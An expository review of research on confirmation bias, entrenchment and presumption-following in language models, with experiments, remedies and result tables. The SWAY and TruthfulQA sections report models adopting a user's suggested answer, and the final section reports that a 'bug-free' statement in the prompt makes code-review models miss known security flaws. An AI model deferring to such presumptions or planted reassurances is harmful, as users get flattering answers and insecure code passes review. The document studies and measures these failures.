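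Dual-Goal's largest gain by far was on rules about positive and negative numbers. Having to describe MED may have led models to try negative numbers after starting from positive ones, although the averages can't confirm this.

There is thus little reason to expect more counterexample tests to help when the true rule is narrower than the guess. A better instruction would ask for the test most likely to prove the guess wrong, whether or not its numbers fit the guess. In Wason's puzzle, that test uses numbers that don't fit.

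### Training a model to look for counterexamples

A prompt works only when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to build the behavior into the Qwen3 models by distillation. Distillation means training a model to imitate outputs from another model or from the same model under a different prompt. They chose Think-in-Opposites over Dual-Goal because Dual-Goal changes the form of the answers.

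A teacher model played 1,600 training episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Each episode contained 45 tests, which gave 72,000 examples. Each example was the dialogue up to a test and the teacher's next response, including its reasoning. The researchers then replaced the Think-in-Opposites prompt at the start of each dialogue with the ordinary one, so the student saw the same guesses, tests and answers as the teacher, but not the advice to think in opposites.

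Training adjusted the student so that the teacher's response became more probable, one token at a time. The quantity to minimise was:

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | ordinary prompt, dialogue so far, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the teacher's response. The prompt omits the advice, so the student can reproduce the response only by learning to choose such tests without it.

The researchers trained the student only on turns in which the teacher chose a test. They wanted the student to learn how to explore, and training on the teacher's guesses could have taught it which rules to name. For the same reason, they kept episodes in which the teacher never found the rule. The teacher's reasoning before a test may still mention possible rules, so the training data does not fully separate exploring from naming rules.

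These are the results with the ordinary prompt and thinking mode on:

| Student | Teacher | Success | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

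Training each model on its own Think-in-Opposites answers raised its success rate to about what it reached with the prompt itself. The gain was statistically significant for the 32B model and just short of significance for the 8B model (p = 0.053). The 8B model improved most, by 38 percentage points, when it learned from the larger model. Imitating the larger model under the ordinary prompt accounted for 23 of those points, and the counterexample advice added the other 15.

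The hidden rules in the test did not appear in training, but some were similar to rules that did. For instance, the students trained on "all even" and "ascending", and the test included "all odd" and "descending". Testing the students on a different task is a better check of whether they had learned a general habit.

### Transfer to the Blicket task and mathematics

Developmental psychologists designed the Blicket task to study how children learn about causes. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", which can switch on a machine. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together. The player places objects on the machine, sees whether it switches on, and has to work out which objects are blickets.

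Jhaveri and colleagues used four or eight objects, of which two or three were blickets, and added a rule under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine. To guess correctly, a model had to name both the blickets and the rule. Over 192 episodes, an adapted Think-in-Opposites prompt raised success by an average of 9 percentage points in the thinking models and made almost no difference in the others.

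Training on the number puzzle clearly transferred to the unfamiliar Blicket task only in the larger model. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77% without any special prompt, though the untrained model reached 86% with the prompt. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 32% to 34% after training on its own answers and to 38% after training on the larger model's, but neither change was statistically significant.

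The researchers also tested mathematical self-correction. A model attempted a problem and, if its answer was wrong, learned that it was wrong and tried again, up to five times. The share of problems solved by the last attempt was:

| Model | AIME 2025, before training | AIME 2025, after | BeyondAIME, before training | BeyondAIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

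AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and BeyondAIME is a harder set of problems. Both gains for the 8B model were statistically significant (p = 0.039 and 0.041), but neither gain for the 32B model was. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the larger model had less to correct.

Oddly, the smaller model improved at mathematics but not at the Blicket task, which is much closer to its training. The 72,000 examples from long dialogues may have taught it to handle repeated attempts better, whether or not the tests in them were counterexamples. Training a copy of the model on tests it generated under the ordinary prompt, then giving it the same problems, would show how much of the gain came from Think-in-Opposites.

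The mathematics test also gave only accurate feedback, so a model could not do worse by being more willing to change an answer it was told was wrong. Telling the model that some correct answers were wrong would show whether the training had also made it too willing to abandon them.

To check whether training had damaged other abilities, the researchers tested the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.9% after it learned from its own answers, and Qwen3-32B's was almost unchanged at 93%. These results are reassuring about basic mathematics, but they don't show whether abilities outside mathematics were damaged.

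### Finding good evidence and drawing the right conclusion

In rule discovery, every answer is reliable and a single one can refute a guess. With investment evidence, a model must instead weigh, for example, three reasons to sell against two reasons to buy. It could learn to search for reasons to sell and still give them too little weight. I:C can't detect this fault because it measures only which tests a model chooses. A closer measure would be how often models keep a guess that an answer has already ruled out.

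An earlier Blicket study, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), separated the two skills more directly. It let models explore with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets, and then asked whether each object was a blicket. The models did worse with AND rules than with OR rules. With eight objects, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of blickets and rule. By the end of an episode, GPT-4o had on average narrowed these to one or two under an OR rule but only to about 40 under an AND rule. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still had about 65 left under an AND rule, no better than a program that moved objects at random.

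A program that always chose the most informative action identified the blickets every time under both kinds of rule, so AND rules are not inherently too hard to find.

The researchers then gave the models the observations that this program had collected, which ruled out every explanation but one. All the models improved on AND rules, so poor exploration had been part of the problem. But all except DeepSeek-R1 still made a noticeable number of mistakes, so they also had trouble drawing the right conclusion from sufficient evidence.

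In one problem that GPT-4o got wrong, objects 2 and 5 were both blickets under an AND rule. The model incorrectly wrote that the machine had switched on with object 2 alone, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. A prompt that improves the choice of tests would not correct that kind of error.

Part of the difficulty seems to be a prior bias toward OR rules. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the final observations fit either an AND or an OR rule, but earlier observations of the same machine pointed to AND. Four-year-olds tended to use the earlier evidence and infer an AND rule, while adults and most of the models still tended to favor OR. The researchers speculate that the models may have learned this bias from text written by adults.

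Newer models do better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models and a group of adults a version of the task with four objects and required them to name both the blickets and the rule. GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 AND episodes and all 24 OR episodes, while the adults who chose their own tests solved 34 of 51 AND episodes and 48 of 51 OR episodes. The other five models did worse than the adults on AND rules. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved every OR episode but only 8 of 24 AND episodes. GPT-5's results show that language models don't always favor OR rules, but a model that does can still score well on OR rules, the more familiar kind.

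As another remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a model for many possible explanations, removed duplicates and treated the rest as equally likely. The model then chose actions to eliminate as many explanations as possible, regardless of whether those actions fit its current guess. It discarded the explanations that the results ruled out and repeated the process. When models started with enough different explanations, they explored better and did as well on AND rules as on OR rules.

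This method works for narrow rules as well as broad ones, so it answers Klayman and Ha's objection better than a general instruction to seek counterexamples. It also differs from self-questioning prompts, in which a model reconsiders an answer without collecting new evidence. It mainly requires the model to include the right explanation among its candidates, which is much easier when the task involves eight objects and two rules than when it involves explaining why a share price might fall.

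## Reconsidering a first answer: self-questioning, hidden answers and tests of entrenchment

When a user asks a model to reconsider an answer, that answer is usually still in the model's context. It adds no evidence, but the model may treat it as a reason to keep the same view. One remedy is to hide the answer before asking again, and another is to ask the model to look for mistakes in it.

### Hiding the first answer

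Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked again after giving them advice. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or put "xx" in its place. The advice supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. It agreed with the first answer, disagreed or consisted only of "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could pair any advice with any accuracy. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which answered 2,000 questions under every combination.

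This experiment would be impossible with people, because they remember their answers. A language model's only record of its earlier answer is the text in its prompt, so deleting the answer from the prompt removes it completely.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When given no advice, it never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview behaved similarly, changing 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones.

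The researchers then compared Gemma's confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule would give. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Hiding the answer removed almost all of the overconfidence when there was no advice, but it left the model far too unsure of itself when the advice opposed its answer. Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have in response to opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as far in response to supporting advice. Seeing its own answer had raised Gemma's confidence enough to mask this overreaction. GPT-4o overreacted so strongly that its confidence was 25 points too low even when it could see its answer.

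A Bayesian reasoner should give up its answer only if an adviser who disagrees has an accuracy higher than the reasoner's own confidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds fall to 4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7 to 1, or 63% confidence, so the model should keep its answer. When Gemma's answer was hidden and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence had been above 96%. Even when the adviser had 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched after a disagreement if Gemma's confidence had been below 77%.

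Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models they tested did not show confirmation bias in the strict sense, since the models gave too much weight to opposing advice rather than supporting advice. A visible answer works more like a prior leaning, raising the model's starting confidence without making it discount later advice.

In a variation, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% and 31.3%), so relabelling an answer may work as well as hiding it. But the researchers also told Gemma in the new prompt that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could explain some of the effect of relabelling.

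The researchers gave Gemma a trivial task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. In about a quarter of trials, it kept a plainly wrong answer because the prompt attributed that answer to Gemma.

Kumaran and colleagues do not report how many final answers were right in each condition, so the harm to correct answers is unknown. The design could not have given a realistic estimate anyway, because Gemma was right about three-quarters of the time. Advice that always contradicted it was therefore wrong about that often, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. Hiding the model's first answer looks like a good remedy when a user only wants a fresh opinion. When the prompt also contains someone else's view, hiding the answer may make the model too deferential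 instead of too stubborn.

### How an early belief shapes written reasoning

A model may favour an option before it has written anything at all. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this by recording the probability that a model gave to each option when it had to answer immediately. They treated low entropy, meaning that most of the probability was on one option, as a strong belief. They then let the model reason in writing (a "chain of thought") and split the process in two:

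P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Q is the question, R is the written reasoning and A is the final answer. An early belief can affect the reasoning the model writes (the first factor) or how the model uses that reasoning (the second).

Wan and colleagues found signs of both. Their most detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, used less of it to explain why the other options were wrong, and more often chose the answer it had initially favored. The quality of the reasoning also had less influence on its final answer.

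They then gave one model another model's reasoning for a different answer. Models with strong initial beliefs followed that reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases, compared with 57% to 83% for models with weak initial beliefs.

As in the stock experiment, this resistance does not prove that the models gave opposing reasons too little weight, since a confident model should need stronger reasons to change its answer. An easy question also needs less explanation. The effect on accuracy is more suggestive. Reasoning lowered Mistral-7B's score on the common-sense questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, while OLMo2-7B, whose initial beliefs were weaker, improved from 62.3% to 76.6%. But OLMo2's lower starting score also left it more room to improve.

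Newer models also repeat their first errors. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, had models answer questions immediately and then again with full reasoning. On MuSR, a set of puzzles told as stories, Qwen3-8B repeated 61.9% of its wrong immediate answers after reasoning, and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model repeated 58.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the smaller model repeated 26.2% and the larger one 32.4%, so the larger model was not consistently less likely to repeat an error.

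A model that repeats an error may not have been influenced by its first answer, because one gap in its knowledge could produce both errors. A better way to isolate that influence is to compare the model's second answers when the first is shown and when it is hidden, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

### Asking "could you be wrong?"

People often make better judgements after considering why they might be mistaken. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, tried the same approach on ChatGPT-4o by asking a question in a new chat and then following the answer with "Could you be wrong?" Hills ran each of three examples more than ten times and saw similar responses every time. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gave comparable results.

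In one example, ChatGPT had to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words. It assigned Sara to all the words about home and family and John to all the words about work. After the follow-up question, it acknowledged that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

Another example was a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had invented to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. ChatGPT had to choose which of several descriptions of people would go with the highest rate of the disease. It picked one, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was also an option. After the follow-up, it pointed out that the disease appeared to be fictional.

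The last example was the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people offered more options choose less often or are less satisfied. ChatGPT first described the effect without mentioning that a review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. When asked whether it could be wrong, it brought up the failed replications.

The explanation of the choice effect clearly improved because it now included something important that the original had left out. In the other two examples, the model listed objections but made no new decision. Hills builds on a human experiment in which participants considered how their first estimate might be wrong and then made a second, and the researchers combined the two. The ChatGPT procedure doesn't include a second estimate.

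Hills did not score the responses or try the question on answers that were already correct. This is a serious gap because all three published replies begin with an admission that the answer could be wrong. If a model admits this after every answer, the admission doesn't help the user judge whether the answer is right.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, did count the effect on correct answers. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, answer each question, then asked it again with an added line beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". On mathematics problems its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 went from right to wrong.

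These totals make the model look better at spotting its mistakes than it was. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it started with about 217,000 wrong answers and only about 103,000 right ones. If a model that was right 80% of the time changed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would fall to about 66%. A stronger model would probably do better, but the example shows why a gain in accuracy on hard questions may not carry over to easy ones.

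The same calculation for cryptic crosswords, and for a more selective method, gives these rates:

| Test | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23% | 23% |
| Cryptic crosswords, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7% | 62% |
| *REIN* | 11.0% | 0.9% |

On the crosswords, the model corrected 5,380 wrong answers and changed 5,004 correct answers to wrong ones. Answering a second time at random would also produce roughly equal numbers of each, so there is little sign that reconsidering helped.

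The last row comes from *REIN* (2026), which combines reflection on a draft answer with the option to abstain. It corrected only 82 of 747 wrong drafts, but it spoiled only 22 of 2,454 right ones. This is much better evidence that a model can tell good answers from bad ones. In most of the 262 cases where it gave no substantive answer, the draft had been wrong or unreliable.

Asking for reconsideration only when the model is unsure can help protect correct answers from being changed. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found larger gains on questions where the model's first attempt had high entropy. Leaving the decision to the model seems less promising. Qwen2.5-7B changed its approach unprompted in only 1.5% of its attempts at the mathematics problems, and was right in 28% of those attempts compared with 66% of the others. Harder problems probably account for part of that difference. But in the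 1.5B model, attempts with a change of approach were still less accurate than other attempts at the same problem.

In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), models could keep reflecting until they rated their reasoning satisfactory. GPT-4o did so straight away on more than 85% of questions. Stopping there could be sensible if most of its answers were right, but it leaves few chances to catch a confident mistake.

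### The Martingale Score

A single revision rarely shows whether a model is entrenched. A forecaster who moves from 70% to 80% may have thought of a good new reason, or may just have talked themselves further into an existing view. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for a pattern over many questions instead.

Their method uses a property of Bayesian reasoning. If you already expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today. The average of your possible later beliefs must therefore equal your present belief:

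E[later belief | starting belief] = starting belief

A Bayesian reasoner still changes its mind, but nobody can predict the direction of the change from its starting belief alone. To test this, He and colleagues fit a straight line:

later belief − starting belief = β₀ + M × starting belief + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to move up relative to beliefs which start low. Here are two invented reasoners who each answer four questions:

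| Starting belief | Later belief, entrenched | Later belief, unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 40% | 38% | 35% |
| 60% | 62% | 55% |
| 80% | 85% | 85% |

The entrenched reasoner has a score of 0.17, so each extra 10 points of starting belief adds 1.7 points to the revision. The other reasoner revises by 5 points every time, so its score is zero.

A score of zero does not guarantee good reasoning. A model that ignored all evidence and never revised its beliefs would score zero. So would one that always became 10 points more favourable to buying a share, because the constant β₀ would absorb the shift. The score can therefore help show whether a remedy reduces bias, but not whether the model still responds to evidence.

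He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models in three domains. The models forecast events, judged opinions from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their own views) and decided whether an AI conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves that defended an opposing position. For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt had a positive score.

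The researchers also tried a critical-thinking prompt that begins "Always consider the possibility that you may be wrong". Averaging their published scores over the six models gives:

| Domain | Step by step | Step by step, critical prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | −0.014 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.123 |

These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. The critical prompt had little effect except in forecasting, and nearly all of the improvement there came from Gemini, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Across all the tests, the difference between this prompt and no prompt was not statistically significant. A prompt telling models to argue only for their existing belief increased entrenchment in forecasting.

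He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but the averages clearly support this only for forecasting. Debate also led to smaller revisions, which can lower the entrenchment score on their own. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models built specifically for reasoning, was significantly less entrenched than the others.

Entrenchment was associated with less accurate forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. With step-by-step reasoning, setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those near 0.04 did worse. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt. They found no such relationship for paper decisions, which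 they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

A weakness of the method is that it measures belief indirectly. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave its own estimate of the probability after every step, so the score partly reflects how persuasive GPT-4o found the reasoning. Other judges, including two people who each rated about 20 problems, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, so the estimates are probably not arbitrary. But this agreement does not show what the model itself would have answered at each step.

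### Answers from models that have not seen the first one

Another option is to let a model choose between two of its own answers, but it judges them poorly. Shen and Yao collected cases in which Qwen3-8B was confident of one answer partway through its reasoning and gave a different one at the end. When they showed the model both answers without labelling which came first, it chose the later one more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it in 6.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. Three other models that read the full reasoning behind both answers had nearly the same preference.

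Their remedy is to give the original question, without either answer, to three different models (DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini). A vote then decides between the two answers, or replaces both if at least two of the models agree on another answer. The method uses these models only when the original model's two answers differ, which happened on about 17% of questions.

Shen and Yao explain why asking the same model more times might not work as well. Let p be the average accuracy of the voters and κ the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The expected lead of the right answer is:

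Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Suppose voters are right 40% of the time, and Δ is the correct answer's share of all votes minus the share of the most common wrong answer. If 90% of the wrong votes go to the same answer, Δ is 0.40 − 0.54 = −0.14, and adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. If the most common wrong answer gets only 40% of the wrong votes, Δ is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, and adding voters makes a correct result more likely. Repeated attempts by one model tend to make the same mistake, so they resemble the first case.

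Across seven benchmarks, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.5% to 75.0% but used about 2.6 times as many tokens. A version in which the models read one another's answers before voting reached 74.0% and used even more tokens. When three copies of Qwen3-8B replaced the outside models, they were right on only 19% of the disputed questions in one benchmark, compared with 54% for the outside models.

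Some of this advantage may come from the outside models being more capable, rather than from their independence. The gains were smaller, at 1.1 and 2.5 percentage points, when the original model had 80 billion parameters. A panel of different models no stronger than Qwen3-8B would be a fairer test of independence. Shen and Yao report only overall accuracy, so we don't know how many correct answers the panel overturned. On a mathematics benchmark where Qwen3-8B was initially right 98.0% of the time, its accuracy fell to 97.7%.

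## Beliefs introduced by the wording of a question

The wording of a question can introduce a belief that the model did not learn in training. When someone asks why a claim is true, the model may support it, even if it would have rejected the claim in response to a neutral question.

Kim and Torr give the example of a question about the flavour enhancer MSG. The neutral wording is "Has MSG been scientifically proven to be harmful to humans in small doses?" In a second wording, the user asks which health risks scientists have proven MSG to cause, and so presumes that there are some. In other versions, the user asks only for the evidence that supports the claim, or only for the evidence that challenges it.

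### How much the wording matters

Kim and Torr tested three small models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA. They used a neutral wording and six biased ones, and asked the questions both in open-ended form and with two answers to choose from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Open, neutral | Open, biased wordings | Two options, neutral | Two options, biased wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
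| Phi-3 Mini | 27.0 | 19.6 to 40.0 | 24.8 | 23.8 to 25.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.2 | 52.1 to 65.9 | 68.2 | 67.3 to 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 42.7 to 53.2 | 71.2 | 71.0 to 71.9 |

The wording affected open answers a good deal but had almost no effect on two-option questions. Seeing the true answer as an option may keep a model from accepting a false assumption. But it is unclear from the paper whether the biased wording appeared alongside the options, so this explanation needs to be tested separately. Phi-3 Mini scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the scoring program counted any reply without a recognisable letter as wrong.

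Some of the errors on open questions may also come from the model doing what the user asked. For example, if a user asks for evidence that MSG is harmful and the model supplies the little there is, a judge comparing its answer with "MSG is safe" would mark it wrong. Kim and Torr accept that one-sided answers are fine when the user wants one side.

### How MoLaCE works

Their remedy, MoLaCE (Mixture of Latent Concept Experts), is a form of activation steering that uses several strengths at once.

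The researchers first build a steering vector, d, for the presumed belief using contrastive activation addition. They take five pairs of prompts that differ in stance, such as "what evidence supports" and "what evidence challenges" the same claim, and record the activations at each prompt's last token, halfway through the model's layers.

The second step is to create seven versions of the model by steering it along d with strengths m from −3 to 3, where m = 0 is the ordinary model. Kim and Torr use several strengths because no single one suited every question. In one test on Llama, the model answered 17% to 38% of questions correctly at any single strength, but at least one of the seven versions was right on about 70% of questions. The 70% figure overstates how well the method works, since seven attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer by luck, and a user wouldn't know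 which attempt to pick.

The third step is to weight the versions. The method measures how closely the prompt's activations point along d, using cosine similarity, s, which runs from −1 to 1. It then centres a bell curve on 3s:

w(m) ∝ exp(−(m − 3s)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the width of the curve. With s = 1/3 and σ = 1, the version with m = 1 would get 40% of the weight and its two neighbours 24% each. The method draws the final weights at random around this curve.

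Finally, the method averages the versions' predictions for each new token:

P(token) = Σ w(m) × P(token from version m)

All seven versions then continue from the same chosen token, so the user sees a single answer.

The third step is puzzling because, as written, it gives the most weight to the versions that push further in the direction the prompt already points, and correcting a presumption would seem to require the opposite. According to an appendix, the experiments used a "neutralize" setting, but its formula isn't given, so the method is hard to reproduce from the paper alone.

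### MoLaCE compared with debate

MoLaCE is meant to replace multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. Kim and Torr argue that debate can't correct a loaded question because every copy starts from the same wording. MoLaCE instead creates variety by steering its versions of the model in different directions.

They compared it with a two-round debate among four copies. These are the percentage results on open TruthfulQA questions. The positive and negative wordings ask for opposite evidence, and the last column shows the percentage of questions that a model got right under all three wordings.

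| Model | Method | Neutral | Positive | Negative | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 27.0 | 40.0 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Debate | 30.3 | 28.3 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | MoLaCE | 45.1 | 39.2 | 43.3 | 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 64.2 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Debate | 60.6 | 43.4 | 37.4 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MoLaCE | 74.2 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.8 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
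| Llama-3.1-8B | Debate | 33.3 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MoLaCE | 51.1 | 55.2 | 52.1 | 23.0 |

The figures here come from the paper's appendix because its main table swaps the unaided scores of Phi and Llama in the last column. With the correct scores, Llama's gain on that measure is about 2 percentage points, rather than the reported rise from 4% to 23%.

MoLaCE made the models less sensitive to wording. The gap between the best and worst wording fell from 18.8 to 5.9 points for Phi, from 12.1 to 7.0 for Mistral and from 8.9 to 4.2 for Llama.

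But much of the gain in accuracy must have another cause. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, the wording changed Mistral's unaided score by less than 2 points, yet MoLaCE raised that score from about 61% to 86%. Removing the effect of wording can't explain a gain that large. One possible reason is that MoLaCE could write answers of up to 256 tokens, twice the limit for the unaided model. Running the unaided model with the same settings would show how much the steering contributed.

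MoLaCE also made one model less consistent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it raised Llama's accuracy under each wording, but the share of questions Llama got right under all three wordings fell from 59.0% to 49.9%. Answers generated with MoLaCE were sampled more randomly than those from the unaided model, which may explain the drop.

Debate was not always harmful, since it raised Mistral's score on neutral BoolQ questions from 61.9% to 72.9%. The comparison also did not include debate among different models. Their errors may overlap less, as Shen and Yao's results with a panel of outside models suggested.

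Kim and Torr say that MoLaCE needs "only a fraction of the computation" of debate, but they report no measurements. A rough calculation supports a modest reduction. The seven versions are identical up to the layer where steering begins, so an efficient program could run the first half of the model once and the second half seven times. This would take about as much computation as four ordinary answers. Four copies debating over two rounds write eight answers, and the second round has longer prompts.

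None of the prompts contained evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model using MoLaCE still responds to good evidence.

### Considering the opposite presumption

A prompt can do something similar without access to activations. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added a user's opinion to a question and then added the opposite opinion to the same question. Their score is:

S = log₁₀(share choosing an answer when the user suggests it / share choosing it when the user suggests the opposite)

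A score of 0 means the suggestion has no effect, and a score of 1 means the model gives an answer ten times as often when the user suggests it. Most of the six models scored above 0, and they scored higher when the user sounded certain.

Testing both directions guards against misinterpreting a model's answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which phrasing questions to invite agreement made models favour "no". The experiment ran in only one direction, so its results couldn't show whether the models were disagreeing with the user or generally preferred the word "no".

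Bhalla and Gligorić tried two remedies on contested yes-or-no questions. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. The second remedy was to give the model ten worked examples, which showed how to identify what the user had presumed, consider the answer under the opposite presumption, and then answer from general knowledge. When the user sounded certain, these examples lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected to −0.37, meaning it gave an answer less than half as often when the user suggested it as when the user suggested the opposite.

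The comparison favours the worked examples, because models given them could reason before answering, while models given the plain instruction had to reply with a single token. Contested questions also have no agreed answer, so a score near 0 shows that a model is consistent, not that it is accurate. Bhalla and Gligorić do report that the models still responded to genuine evidence, which the MoLaCE experiment did not check.

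### A suggested price

A prompt can introduce a belief by suggesting a number. Cohen and Hage-Youssef of McGill University asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt (*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, hosted on the website of the consultancy CRA). Their prompt gave production costs, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. Some versions added a sentence saying that a particular person or firm had suggested a price. Without that sentence, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

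| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude's average change | GPT's average change |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 |

The experiment is a sound measurement, with 300 runs for each combination of price and source, but it covers only one product. Psychologists call this pull toward a number *anchoring*. Some movement is reasonable, since an experienced adviser's price is evidence about the market. When the suggested price was $52, Claude moved its own price three times as far for the consulting firm McKinsey as for an intern. GPT's response to a suggestion of $1,000 is harder to defend, because it raised its price by $7.89 when the suggestion came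 from an intern and by only $2.81 when it came from McKinsey.

GPT also raised its price when the suggestion was close to its usual answer. When an intern suggested $58, GPT's average moved away from the suggestion, to about $63. Part of GPT's increase after the $70 suggestion is therefore not anchoring. Compared with its average after the $58 suggestion, GPT's average was about $8 lower after the $47 suggestion and about $8 higher after the $70 suggestion.

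Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested no remedy, but one of their variations shows that it matters which part of a prompt someone removes, because removing facts can leave a model with less reason to question a suggestion. When they left out the target margin and the cost of winning a customer, Claude chose exactly the suggested $78 in 27.2% of runs, up from 14.8%. GPT's rate of adopting its high suggestion fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.7%.

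### Removing descriptions from code review

Programmers usually describe their changes to a program, and a model reviewing the code reads the description too. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reassuring statement affects the review. They gave four older models 247 files with known security flaws, using either a neutral prompt or one saying the code was free of a particular kind of flaw. They also gave the models 250 repaired files. All figures are percentages of files.

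| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, "bug-free" | Real flaw found, neutral | Real flaw found, "bug-free" | Repaired files flagged, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 | 3.6 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 | 79.4 | 40.5 | 36.8 | 92.8 |
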